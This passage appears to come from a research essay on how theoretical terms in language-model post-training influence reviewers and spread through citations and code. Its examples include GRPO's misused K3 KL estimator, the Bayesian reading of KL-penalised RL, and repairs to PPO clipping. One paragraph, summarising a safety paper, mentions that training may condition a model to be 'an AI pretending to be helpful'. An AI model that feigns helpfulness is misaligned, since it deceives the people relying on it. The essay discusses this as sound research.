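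Technical wording may not cause the effect. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, from 2015, found that longer explanations got higher ratings whether or not they mentioned the brain, and that neuroscience raised ratings independently of length. In another experiment, technical terms such as "fMRI imaging" did no better than plain ones such as "brain scans". People seemed to like explanations that referred to the brain, even when the wording was simple.

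The closest parallel to borrowed terms comes from experiments that add irrelevant words from a more fundamental science to an explanation, such as chemistry to an explanation of a biological finding. Earlier work reported that this also raises ratings. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried to repeat the result in three preregistered online experiments, sometimes with identical materials, and failed each time. They suggest that the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

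The experts who resisted irrelevant neuroscience in these studies knew neuroscience, the field that supplied the irrelevant material. Similarly, Eriksson's participants with technical degrees knew some mathematics. A reviewer of an alignment paper may be an expert on training language models but a novice in the theory that the paper borrows. Someone who has trained dozens of models with PPO may never have studied the identification of causal effects or the conditions for a convergence proof. For such a reviewer, the results for novices may be more relevant than the results for experts.

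### Papers with more equations get fewer citations

In biology, papers with more equations tend to be cited less, which suggests that equations don't impress scientists in general. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) were concerned that experimental studies rarely built on relevant theory. Physics World reported that they analysed 649 papers from three leading journals in ecology and evolution and found that each additional equation per page was associated with 28% fewer citations on average. If this compounds, three more equations per page would be associated with about 63% fewer.

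The study shows a correlation, which has possible explanations other than readers' dislike of equations. James Gibbons, an environmental scientist at Bangor University, replied that biologists may be right to ignore most theoretical papers, because most proposed theories are probably wrong and only those with empirical support deserve attention. Papers with many equations also contain more theory, and citation counts can't separate their effects. Gibbons saw very little evidence that an author could change a paper's citations by adding or removing equations, though he agreed that theory should be made more accessible to biologists.

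A similar dispute followed in physics, where readers have much more mathematical training. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Equation-dense papers receive fewer citations*, reanalysed other researchers' data on papers in two volumes of *Physical Review Letters* and again found that papers with more equations received fewer citations. Nearly all of these papers are four pages long and none has an appendix, so the number of equations is easy to compare. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), who had collected the data, argued in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that the data were too noisy to support any clear trend.

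Neither study contradicts the idea that equations sway reviewers, because every paper in them had already passed peer review. Reviewers' liking for equations could even explain why papers with more equations got fewer citations. Suppose reviewers score a paper's quality out of 10, add a point if it has many equations, and accept any paper that reaches 7. Papers with many equations then need a quality of only 6, so the accepted ones will be weaker on average and will probably get fewer citations. For alignment papers, these studies support at most a warning to authors that an equation that helps with reviewers may lose them readers.

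### Are equations a sign of good work in machine learning?

It might be sensible for reviewers to give equations some credit if papers with more mathematics were more reliable. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) offers some evidence on this. Over six years, Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at their authors' code, and counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Raff reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

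Raff then compared the outcomes with 26 features of the papers. Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproducible, but the number of proofs made no significant difference. Papers that Raff classed as theoretical were reproduced less often than expected, while purely empirical papers and those that combined theory with practical detail did better. Whether a paper looked intimidating at first glance was unrelated to its reproducibility.

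Equations seem to make papers harder to follow. Papers that Raff could implement after a single reading averaged 2.25 equations per page, and the rest averaged between 3.6 and 3.9. Papers with more equations did not describe significantly more difficult algorithms.

The result for equations is not very secure. With 26 features, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. The p-value for equations is 0.004, but the strictest correction for multiple tests multiplies it by 26, raising it to about 0.10, above the 5% threshold. Raff also did all the reproducing alone and chose the papers out of personal interest. Raff could not reproduce any of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness, and warns that this may reflect a lack of expertise in those topics.

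A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), examined how long it took to reproduce a paper, as well as whether anyone managed it. Papers with some equations, up to five per page, were reproduced faster than papers with none. More proofs also went with faster reproduction, up to about one proof for every two pages. The paper recommends putting a few necessary equations in the main text and the full proofs in an appendix.

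The two studies suggest that the number of equations is a poor guide to whether a paper's results will hold up, so a reviewer who rewarded quantity would be making a mistake. Neither study measured what reviewers thought of the papers, so they don't show that reviewers reward equations. The evidence is also weaker for alignment papers, because Raff included nothing published after 2017 and never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, as much post-training research does.

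### Do reviewers ask for theory?

There is less evidence that reviewers ask for theory than that adding equations or theoretical words to a paper raises its ratings. Lipton and Steinhardt write that peer reviewers in machine learning value technical novelty highly, and that authors may emphasise complex models and fancy mathematics to satisfy them. But a reviewer who wants a new network design may have no interest in a theorem, and an author who responds by making the model more complicated has not borrowed any theoretical vocabulary.

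Some conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can count how often reviewers ask for theory. They would have to count three kinds of request separately: requests for a proof, requests to explain why a method works (which an ablation could answer better), and requests to correct or remove theory. For example, a reviewer who pointed out that PPO's clipping doesn't limit the distance between policies would be making the third kind of request. Comparing the submitted and final versions would then show how often authors added a theorem after a reviewer asked for one.

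Even a careful count of reviewers' requests for theory would miss part of the effect, because authors who expect such a request will include the theorem in the first version. A low count could mean that reviewers don't care about theory, or that authors already supply it. Lipton, for example, received his advice before any reviewer had a chance to complain. Finding out why authors include theory would require asking them, preferably about particular theorems in their own papers. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work.

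The suspicion that equations and theoretical words sway reviewers is common enough that opinion pieces joke about it. The last trick in *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) is to use buzzwords and pretty plots to "whip your readers into submission". Minhas and colleagues call their article semi-humorous and give no data on whether the trick works.

Unneeded theory takes up space even if it doesn't impress anybody. Under a fixed page limit, a theorem that doesn't apply leaves less room to describe the reward model or the learning rate. The papers that Raff found hardest to read were on average three to six pages shorter than the others, and Raff suspects that page limits push out implementation details. Raff proposes higher page limits and wants reviewers to assess explicitly whether a paper gives enough algorithmic detail.

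### An experiment on reviewers

Neither Eriksson's experiment nor the neuroscience studies asked reviewers to judge full papers in their own field. An experiment that did so could begin with 40 unpublished papers on post-training, used with their authors' permission. Each would exist in five versions:

- a plain description of the method and results
- the same text with borrowed terms, such as "trust region" where the plain version has "moving reference"
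- the plain text with a correct theorem that doesn't cover the method as used
- the plain text with a theorem that does cover it
- the plain text with an extra passage of the same length and no mathematics

Each reviewer would receive several papers in randomly chosen versions, but never two versions of the same paper. Using many papers matters because ratings in the online study by Väth and colleagues varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

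If the theorem that doesn't apply led to higher scores than the extra passage, reviewers would be rewarding the appearance of theory. If only the applicable theorem raised scores, they would be rewarding theory for a good reason. Experimenters should also ask reviewers what the method guarantees, for instance whether it limits how far one update can move the policy, because a term can mislead reviewers about a method without changing their scores. Recording each reviewer's training in the relevant theory would show whether knowledge of language models is enough to keep reviewers from being misled, or whether they also need to know the field the term came from.

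The experiment would be large but feasible. It would need about 250 reviews of each version, or 1,250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two versions. That is about six reviews for every version of every paper. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take more than six times as many. Reviewers should have the usual number of papers and the usual deadline, because with more time for each paper they would be more likely to check whether the theorem applies.

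Language models that review papers would be much easier to test than human reviewers, because a model can score all five versions repeatedly without earlier versions affecting later scores. Researchers would need to repeat the test for each new model and each set of reviewing instructions, and the results would not show how people respond.

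## How do theoretical labels spread through citations and code?

Reviewers judge a theoretical label once, before publication. Afterwards, other researchers cite the paper and programmers copy the method without having to repeat the conditions that came with the label. The histories of "internal covariate shift", GRPO's "unbiased" KL estimate and the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty show which conditions later papers and code kept.

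### "Internal covariate shift"

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a neural network during training so that each unit's values have a standard mean and spread within a batch of examples. Its inventors said it helps by reducing internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs while earlier layers are still learning. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the inventors' paper presents this explanation as technical fact without saying how to measure the shift.

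The explanation can't be checked without a specified measure of shift, because reasonable measures disagree. Suppose the values of two units follow bell curves. The first has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves from 0 to 0.5. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its mean moves from 0 to 0.1. The first unit's mean has moved five times as far, but the second unit's shift is four times as large by KL divergence, 0.5 against 0.125. A technique could therefore reduce shift by one measure and increase it by the other.

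The term also lost part of its definition. In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. A classifier trained on daytime photographs and used at night faces covariate shift, since the correct label for a photograph of a cat is still "cat". Lipton and Steinhardt note that the batch normalisation paper describes covariate shift only as a change in the distribution of inputs. Inside a network, the missing condition will often fail, because when the earlier layers change, a pattern of activations that used to mean "cat" may come to mean something else.

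Later work treated the explanation as settled. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a paper that calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks difficult to train. A reader of that sentence would assume that somebody had measured the shift and found it harmful, and so would not notice that the measure was missing. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite work suggesting that the explanation "may be off the mark". They found that a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" listed the batch normalisation paper first, so a student looking up the statistical term would have found the looser meaning before the original one.

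### From a blog post to a loss function

The faulty KL penalty in GRPO goes back to *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short post by Schulman (2020) about estimating the value of a KL divergence from samples. The post mentions that reinforcement learning researchers often use KL "as a diagnostic", a number to watch during training, and it doesn't discuss gradients or losses.

Its advice is sound for that purpose. Schulman compared the three estimates on pairs of bell curves, using 10 million samples. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for the plain estimate K1 and 1.42 times for K3, so K1 would need about 200 times as many samples for the same precision. When the true divergence was 0.5, K2 was off by 25% on average, while K3 had no bias and slightly less noise than K2. Schulman concluded that K3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator"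 than K2.

The ranking changes when software differentiates the estimate as part of a loss, as the table shows. The table's last column gives Tang and Munos's results from the section on the KL penalty.

| Estimate | Bias, as a share of a true KL of 0.5 | Standard deviation, as a multiple of the true KL | Average gradient in a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 2 | zero |
| K2 | 25% | 1.73 | correct |
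| K3 | 0 | 1.7 | that of the swapped divergence |

A year after Schulman's post, people were still using it as he intended. In a 2021 GitHub request, reposted by Lightrun, a user of a PPO library wanted to replace its KL formula because the readings could go negative. K3 solves that problem because it is never negative.

DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, made two changes, as Shah and colleagues recount. It switched from K1 to K3, and it moved the penalty from the reward to the loss. Its stated reason for the move was convenience, since this kept the penalty out of the advantage calculation. The paper credited Schulman and called K3 an "unbiased estimator", which is true of the estimate's value. But it used K3 outside the setting in which the recommendation in Schulman's post made sense, and the post contains no warning about this.

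The wording then passed into documentation. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page in the manual for the widely used training library verl, repeats almost word for word the GRPO inventors' sentence about "directly adding the KL divergence" to the loss. In April 2025, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described the KL divergence as "estimated using the approximator introduced by Schulman et al.", although Schulman wrote the post alone. Tang and Munos found the faulty loss in the TRL library and in another project, Open Instruct, as well as in papers that had borrowed GRPO's design.

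At least one later paper adds a benefit that Schulman never claimed. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that K3 has lower variance than K1 and cannot be negative, "both of which help stabilize training", and cites GRPO's inventors for this. The experiments by Shah and colleagues count against that explanation. K3 has both properties whether it is in the loss or the reward, yet training was stable with K3 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. Shah and colleagues suggest that training was stable because K3 in the loss amounts to penalising KL(reference ‖ policy) at each token.

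### An upside-down ratio

Some copies also changed the formula. Schulman's ratio has the distribution that produced the samples in the denominator, so for GRPO it is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. An appendix to *SeRL* (2025), a paper on training with little data, inverts this ratio in K3. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, does the same. It defines its ratio as the inverse of Schulman's and changes the sign in K1 to match, but it doesn't adjust K3.

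In the two-answer example from the section on the KL penalty, where the reference policy assigns the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the policy assigns each 0.5, the true divergence is 0.51, but the inverted K3 averages 1.27. If a program differentiated the inverted K3 as a loss, it would pull the policy back towards the reference about twice as hard as the exact penalty, with a gradient of 1.11 instead of 0.55. This doesn't show that anyone trained a model with the inverted formula, since code can be correct even when the printed formula is wrong.

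The manual for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library keeps a condition that would help readers notice when K3 is wrongly treated as an estimate of KL divergence. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, K3 is "unbiased only when the scored tokens are actual samples" from the distribution being scored, and otherwise it does not estimate KL divergence in either direction.

The overview with the inverted formula does include the more important correction. It has been revised since 2024 to cite Tang and Munos and now states that K3 is unbiased but its gradient is not. Tang and Munos also invert the ratio in the sentence explaining K3, though their formula is right. Careful people evidently get this ratio wrong, and having a theoretical name for the estimate doesn't prevent the mistake.

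### Have the libraries changed?

Tang and Munos published their correction in June 2025. By December, Ou and colleagues had adopted K2 for diffusion language models, describing it as "known to yield a correct gradient" and citing Tang and Munos. The developers of GRPO also changed their loss that month, writing in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that "we correct the K3 estimator" and citing Schulman. This wording makes the error sound like Schulman's, but K3 was already unbiased for the purpose described in his post. The error came from differentiating K3 and from using samples that an older policy had generated.

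TRL has mostly solved the problem by accident. Vojnovic and Yun reported in early 2025 that its default penalty weight β was 0.04. By June 2026 the default was zero, which switches the penalty off. To explain the change, Hugging Face cites studies in its updated *TRL documentation* that found the KL term "not essential for training with GRPO". The new default avoids the faulty penalty, but the explanation doesn't mention the problem with its gradient. For users who want the penalty, a recipe in TRL's *Paper Index* sets β to 0.001 and turns on a correction called use_bias_correction_kl.

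Somebody added a corrected option to verl that was supposed to report the value of K3 while using the gradient of K2. MaxwellJryao (2026), who wrote a fix that verl accepted in April, found that the option "has never actually worked end-to-end" because it crashed at the first training step that involved the KL penalty. A crash is hard to miss, so probably few people had tried to use it. Schulman's post has been blamed for the original error, but the description of the fix also credits the post with the correction, referring readers to it for a combination of K3's value with K2's gradient that it doesn't contain.

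Verl already supported a correct arrangement, because its older recipe, which puts K1 in the reward, doesn't need the new option. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select this arrangement in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, and report that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the KL loss altogether. In June 2026 the documentation for the Swift training library still gave pseudocode that adds K3 to the loss and differentiates it. The main libraries have changed largely by adding options or dropping the penalty. A user who copies an old configuration file may still get the original loss.

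### The Bayesian reading after 2022

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues stated their result with the condition in the title, "RL with KL penalties", and called their proposal "only preliminary".

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI safety, examines whether developers could safely use a powerful language model as a pure predictor, which forecasts what text would appear under given conditions and has no goals of its own. The Bayesian reading matters more here, because training on human feedback might turn such a predictor into an agent. If that reading is right, training only adds a condition, much as a prompt does, and whatever made the predictor safe may survive.

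Despite this good reason to state the equivalence as fact, the paper presents it conditionally. The key sentence begins "If Korbak et al.'s theoretical result holds in practice", and the paper says that such limiting results are "only suggestive of in-practice behavior". It also does not extend the result to training without an explicit penalty, where developers stop once the policy has moved a certain distance, though it suggests that this difference probably matters little in practice.

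The paper also cautions that even if training does condition the model on something, developers may not know what that is. A reward for helpfulness could correspond to the condition "This is a very helpful AI" or to "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". To narrow this down, the paper suggests asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The reward would then be the log-likelihood that the theory requires.

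The paper cites mode collapse, in which a trained model settles on one kind of answer and ignores others that may be equally good, as evidence that real training departs from the theory. This evidence now looks weaker because GX-Chen and colleagues later found that the exact optimum can itself collapse. Only collapse among answers with equal rewards would still count against the theory.

*SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a simpler way to train from human feedback, came out eight months later and uses Bayesian terms more loosely. It keeps the KL penalty in the formula but says that "we can just perform a Bayesian update of our prior". The same sentence also calls the trained model the posterior, although the posterior is the optimum that training tries to reach. The next step of the derivation distinguishes the two.

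In its abstract, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) appeals to "a known equivalence between RL and Bayesian inference" but drops the condition that the RL objective include a penalty. Korbak and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite about RL without a penalty. The body of the 2026 paper states the objective with its penalty and includes a proof, so only readers who stop at the abstract or introduction get the wrong claim.

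Hwang and colleagues also use the equivalence to try to improve agents built on models that outsiders can't retrain. If the optimum is a posterior, one can sample from it without training the model. Their method runs several copies of an agent at once, estimates how promising each one's progress is, and repeatedly drops weak copies and duplicates strong ones. If the estimates are exact, the results approach samples from the posterior as the number of copies grows.

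In practice they replace the quantity the theory requires, the logarithm of an average of exponentiated rewards, with an ordinary average of future rewards. If an agent is equally likely to earn 0 or 1 and β is 1, the exact figure is 0.62 and the substitute is 0.5. They say this introduces some bias, and report that it performs well against the version that needs more computation. They also allow keeping only the run with the highest reward at the end, but a run chosen this way is no longer a sample from the posterior. The method beat prompting in three test environments, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO.

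Hwang and colleagues cite GRPO as an example when they present the penalised objective. Only a reader who knows about the faulty loss would notice that the Bayesian interpretation doesn't cover GRPO as published.

### Why corrections travel less well than names

The label often remains true after the correction. An author who checks "K3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence" against Schulman's post will find that it is correct. The correction concerns the gradient, a different quantity that the sentence gives readers no reason to check. Similarly, an author who checks the sources for "RL is equivalent to Bayesian inference" will find a proof of an equivalence, but a narrower one than the label suggests.

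Faulty code also keeps running. Shah and colleagues trained models with K3 in the loss, and the models improved steadily. Only a comparison with another arrangement showed that they could have done better. A programmer who copies the loss and sees the reward go up has no reason to look for a paper about its gradient.

A name also gives people a way to refer to a method, which a correction doesn't. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, every later paper will confuse its readers, whether it uses the term or replaces it. They trace "deconvolution" back to a paper that really was about deconvolution. Later papers stretched the word to cover other networks, and one used "upconvolution (deconvolution)" in an attempt to be clear. The correction to the KL loss has no name, which may be why people cite Schulman's post for it.

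A correction can still spread when it is easy to apply. Tang and Munos's finding reached Ou and colleagues and the inventors of GRPO within six months. The fix took a line or two of code, and the people who adopted it were already working on the loss. There is no comparable fix for "internal covariate shift", because an author who drops the phrase needs another explanation to replace it.

### How common is the distortion?

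These three histories can't be used to estimate how often citations drop qualifications, because each was chosen for having something to trace. Citations that keep every qualification attract no attention, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* shows that they exist. The evidence that internal covariate shift became accepted as fact is one sentence that Lipton and Steinhardt quoted as an illustration.

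Measuring how often this happens would require a map of all the papers that repeat a claim and the sources they cite for it. For the KL loss, researchers could draw a random sample of 100 papers that cite GRPO and appeared after June 2025. They would record which KL estimate each paper uses, whether it is in the reward or the loss, and whether the text mentions the gradient. They would also have to read the code, since a paper can print GRPO's full formula even if its experiments set β to zero. Papers that use K3 only to monitor training should count as correct. If 10 of the 100 papers used the faulty loss without comment, the true share could plausibly be between 5% and 18%.

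Shared citation errors could help show who copied from whom. Schulman's post is dated 7 March 2020, but Tang and Munos date it to 2017. Ou and colleagues, who cite Tang and Munos, give the same wrong year. This suggests that they took the reference from that paper or from a source both papers used, though it doesn't show that anyone failed to read the post.

Even a complete map would not show whether theoretical labels are distorted more often than other claims as they spread. The inverted ratio is an ordinary copying error, which can also happen to claims that involve no theory. To attribute such errors to the theory, researchers would need to compare the labels with plain technical claims from the same papers, such as a recommended learning rate, and find that later papers and code more often repeated the plain claims with their conditions intact.

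## Do these words change what researchers believe and choose to study?

Researchers can use a term in hundreds of papers without it changing what anyone believes or does next. But a term could affect research taste in four ways. It could make an open question look settled, lead researchers to fix the part it names, make them overlook alternatives that don't share the name, or make them trust a method because of success elsewhere. Recent work on post-training includes an example of each. These examples show what researchers wrote and built, but we can only infer what they believed.

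### Random rewards and the clipping explanation

"Internal covariate shift" is the standard example of a phrase that makes an open question seem settled. In a more recent case, an explanation was also stated more confidently in print over time, but other researchers kept testing it.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with increasingly uninformative rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

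| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models rarely improved when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards were clearly better for Qwen too. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

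The coin-flip result is puzzling because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a random reward pushes each response down as often as up. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping was the cause. With the usual limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Repeated updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

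There is good evidence that Qwen's habit of writing Python code helps it, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the total gain. Making Qwen begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points.

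The evidence that clipping strengthens the habit is weaker. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, but some unclipped runs with other random seeds did improve. In the June 2025 abstract, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they write that they "show that GRPO exhibits a clipping bias" and present this as the explanation.

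Between the two versions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the Qwen experiment several times with and without clipping. Unclipped training often improved the model, and clipped training sometimes made it worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A Llama model distilled from a stronger one also improved with random rewards and no clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps. Its gradients then exploded at around step 150.

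Chen and colleagues support these results with a calculation that the raw training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiments because, with random rewards, the raw signal pushes in random directions and mostly cancels out, while a small correction that always pushes the same way adds up. If the ratio were 17, their accumulated effects would be equal after about 300 (17²) independent responses, and training uses many thousands.

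Their own explanation is that random rewards help models that are already strong. If c of 16 responses are correct, then in their formula the average loss of useful signal is c(16 − c)/16, which is 3 whether 4 or 12 responses are correct. This loss always equals the whole useful signal, so on average random rewards don't push any model towards correct answers. The formula may help explain why training is smoother for a model that is nearly always right, but it doesn't explain why such a model improves.

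Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the model improved steadily on newly generated calculations only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model to retrieving stored answers. Chen and colleagues think their Llama result is evidence against contamination, but also say that that model's base and teacher were both contaminated.

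Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured scores before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than standard evaluations do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4%. The starting model also matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of an OLMo model changed by different amounts after training on the same responses with the same random rewards.

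*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still calls the question open, so the firmer abstract didn't settle it. The clearest mistake in this episode, crediting gains to a new reward when they depended on the choice of model, didn't require a borrowed term either. Shao and colleagues list many papers that tested new rewards mainly or only on Qwen models. When they tried two of those methods on other model families, the gains often disappeared.

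### Repairs to the clipping rule

If the name "trust region" leads researchers to focus their fixes on the part it names, they would keep working to improve PPO's clipping rule even when other parts of training matter more. They did produce many new versions of the rule in 2025 and 2026.

Clip-Higher, one of the simplest, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. It is meant to slow entropy collapse, in which a model's answers quickly lose their variety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, agree with Qi and colleagues that a fixed limit on the ratio keeps rare tokens from becoming much more likely. A token with a probability of 0.08 can rise only to 0.096 under ordinary clipping and to 0.102 under Clip-Higher before it stops contributing to the gradient.

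BandPO starts from a trust region with a chosen KL radius and calculates the highest and lowest ratio that any policy in that region could give the sampled token. With a radius of 0.05, the token with probability 0.08 can rise to about 0.19, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise only to about 0.97. If total variation replaces KL divergence, the rule becomes a limit on the absolute change in probability, much like DPPO's. Like PPO, BandPO only removes the incentive to move the ratio further, although Li and colleagues write that it "strictly confines the ratio".

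BandPO's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than Clip-Higher's for all four models tested. Loosening BandPO's limits for common tokens lowered the scores, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that clipping bounds "should not be altered heuristically". But their derivation does not give a value for the radius, and they found it by trial. For a 3-billion-parameter model, a radius of 0.05 gave 22.0%, while 0.03 and 0.10 gave 20.4% and 20.3%, slightly below Clip-Higher's 20.5%.

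*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaces clipping with a penalty of λ(r − 1)², where r is the probability ratio. The paper calls clipping "heuristic" and the penalty "principled", because for small updates the KL divergence in either order is about half the variance of the ratio. The approximation is correct, but it fails for the rare tokens that the method is meant to help. With the paper's λ of 0.04 and an advantage of 1, the penalty multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − 0.08(r − 1), which falls to zero at a ratio of 13.5. At a ratio of 100, like that of the rare token in the section on PPO, the factor is −6.9, so the update strongly lowers the token's probability, although the paper says that the penalty preserves the gradient's sign.

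One version of the method trains on fresh responses, and another reuses old ones. On two of the three models, the better version beat Clip-Higher by only 0.15 and 0.05 points. On the third, the version that reuses responses gained 3.3 points, while the other scored 1.4 points below Clip-Higher. The comparison doesn't include Clip-Higher with the same store of old responses, so the gain may come from the reuse.

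A researcher who had never heard of trust regions would still have had good engineering reasons to change the clipping rule. Clipping is part of the default code, its limits are set in a configuration file, and entropy collapse is visible in the training logs. Li and colleagues found that upper limits on tokens with a probability below 0.2 accounted for about 20% of all clipping, and for 60% of it early in an ordinary GRPO run.

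### A problem without a famous name

The mismatch between the programs that generate responses and those that compute gradients is a useful comparison because its name does not come from a famous theory. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability is small but reaches 1.0 for a few tokens, which means that one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

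PPO's clipping can entirely miss a mismatch between the program that generates samples and the program that trains the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this mismatch from the change caused by an update. Suppose the generating program gives a sampled token a probability of 0.40, the training program gives it 0.50 with the same parameters, and an update raises the training program's probability to 0.55. The update ratio is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, which is within PPO's limit. But the mismatch ratio is 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, so the token is now 1.375 times as likely as when the model sampled it.

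Plenty of people worked on this. By January 2026, *FP8-RL* (2026) could list several kinds of repair:

- reweighting or discarding responses on which the two programs disagree
- replaying the generating program's choice of sub-networks during training
- making the two programs calculate in exactly the same way
- using a number format with smaller rounding errors

*P1-VL* (2026), which presents a model for physics olympiads, identifies the mismatch as a key cause of instability and adopts a repair of the first kind. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch also depends on the state of training and grows when gradients are noisy. It lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer and reports better results than with reweighting.

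A problem evidently doesn't need a prestigious name to attract work, and engineering need is enough to explain why people kept changing the clipping rule. The name seems to have had more influence on how they changed it. Clip-Higher only changes a number, while BandPO and the variance penalty start from a distance between policies, and their papers criticise rival rules as heuristic. Even that influence is uncertain, because researchers who like that kind of mathematics may have chosen the vocabulary to match their method.

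There is little evidence from the same period that the name hides alternatives from researchers. Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman point out in *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2026) that some implementations of GRPO make only one pass over each batch by default. The ratio is then always 1 and clipping has no effect, so people may be using an alternative to clipping without ever having thought about one.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) moves further away from PPO. It notes that PPO was designed for settings such as games and robots, whereas solving a mathematics problem is a tree of token choices with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. The method estimates how often each choice would lead to a correct answer if the model made all later choices at random. If half the continuations after one token succeed and none do after another, their values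 are 0.5 and 0, and the model should avoid the second token. The paper shows that researchers can think outside the clipping framework, but published papers can't show which alternatives nobody thought of.

### A "soft trust region" without a radius

Dwyer and colleagues' own method is the best example of a name suggesting more than the mathematics supports. They replace the ratio r with (1 − α)r + α, which corresponds to mixing the new policy with the old one, and call the result a "soft trust region". They prove that, with α = 0.1, the mixture is 90% as far from the old policy as the new policy is.

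But the mixture exists only in the loss, and the unmixed policy generates the next batch of responses. The method doesn't limit how far either one moves. If the unmixed policy moves by a total variation of 0.8, the mixture moves by 0.72. Dwyer and colleagues still describe α as the radius of the region.

Their derivation also shows that the new loss has the same gradient as the unclipped loss, multiplied by 1 − α. They deny that this is the same as lowering the learning rate, arguing that the method adapts each update to the model's earlier probabilities. But the factor in their formula is the same for every token. Adam rescales gradients, which would mostly cancel even this factor.

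With the method, Qwen2-Math-1.5B scored 59.6% on the MATH problems, compared with 52.3% with clipping and 58.3% with a single unclipped pass. Across all the small models and tests, the single pass beat clipping in 13 of 16 comparisons, but it collapsed to 0% in the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model. No experiment compared the method with the same repeated passes using the plain unclipped loss and a learning rate lowered by the factor 1 − α. Given the algebra, the two should perform about equally well.

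Dwyer and colleagues tested different radii by varying α. They would probably have done this whatever the method was called, because varying a new method's main setting is routine. Their choice also fits the idea that a word can steer the choice of experiment, since someone who took the name at face value would be more likely to run this test.

### "Reward" and "optimizer"

Some alignment researchers argue more broadly that reinforcement learning terms such as "reward", "agent" and "optimizer" imply conclusions that nobody has argued for. In the training loop, reward is a number that determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probabilities of tokens. The model doesn't need to represent this number, let alone pursue it, but the word "reward" suggests something that the model wants.

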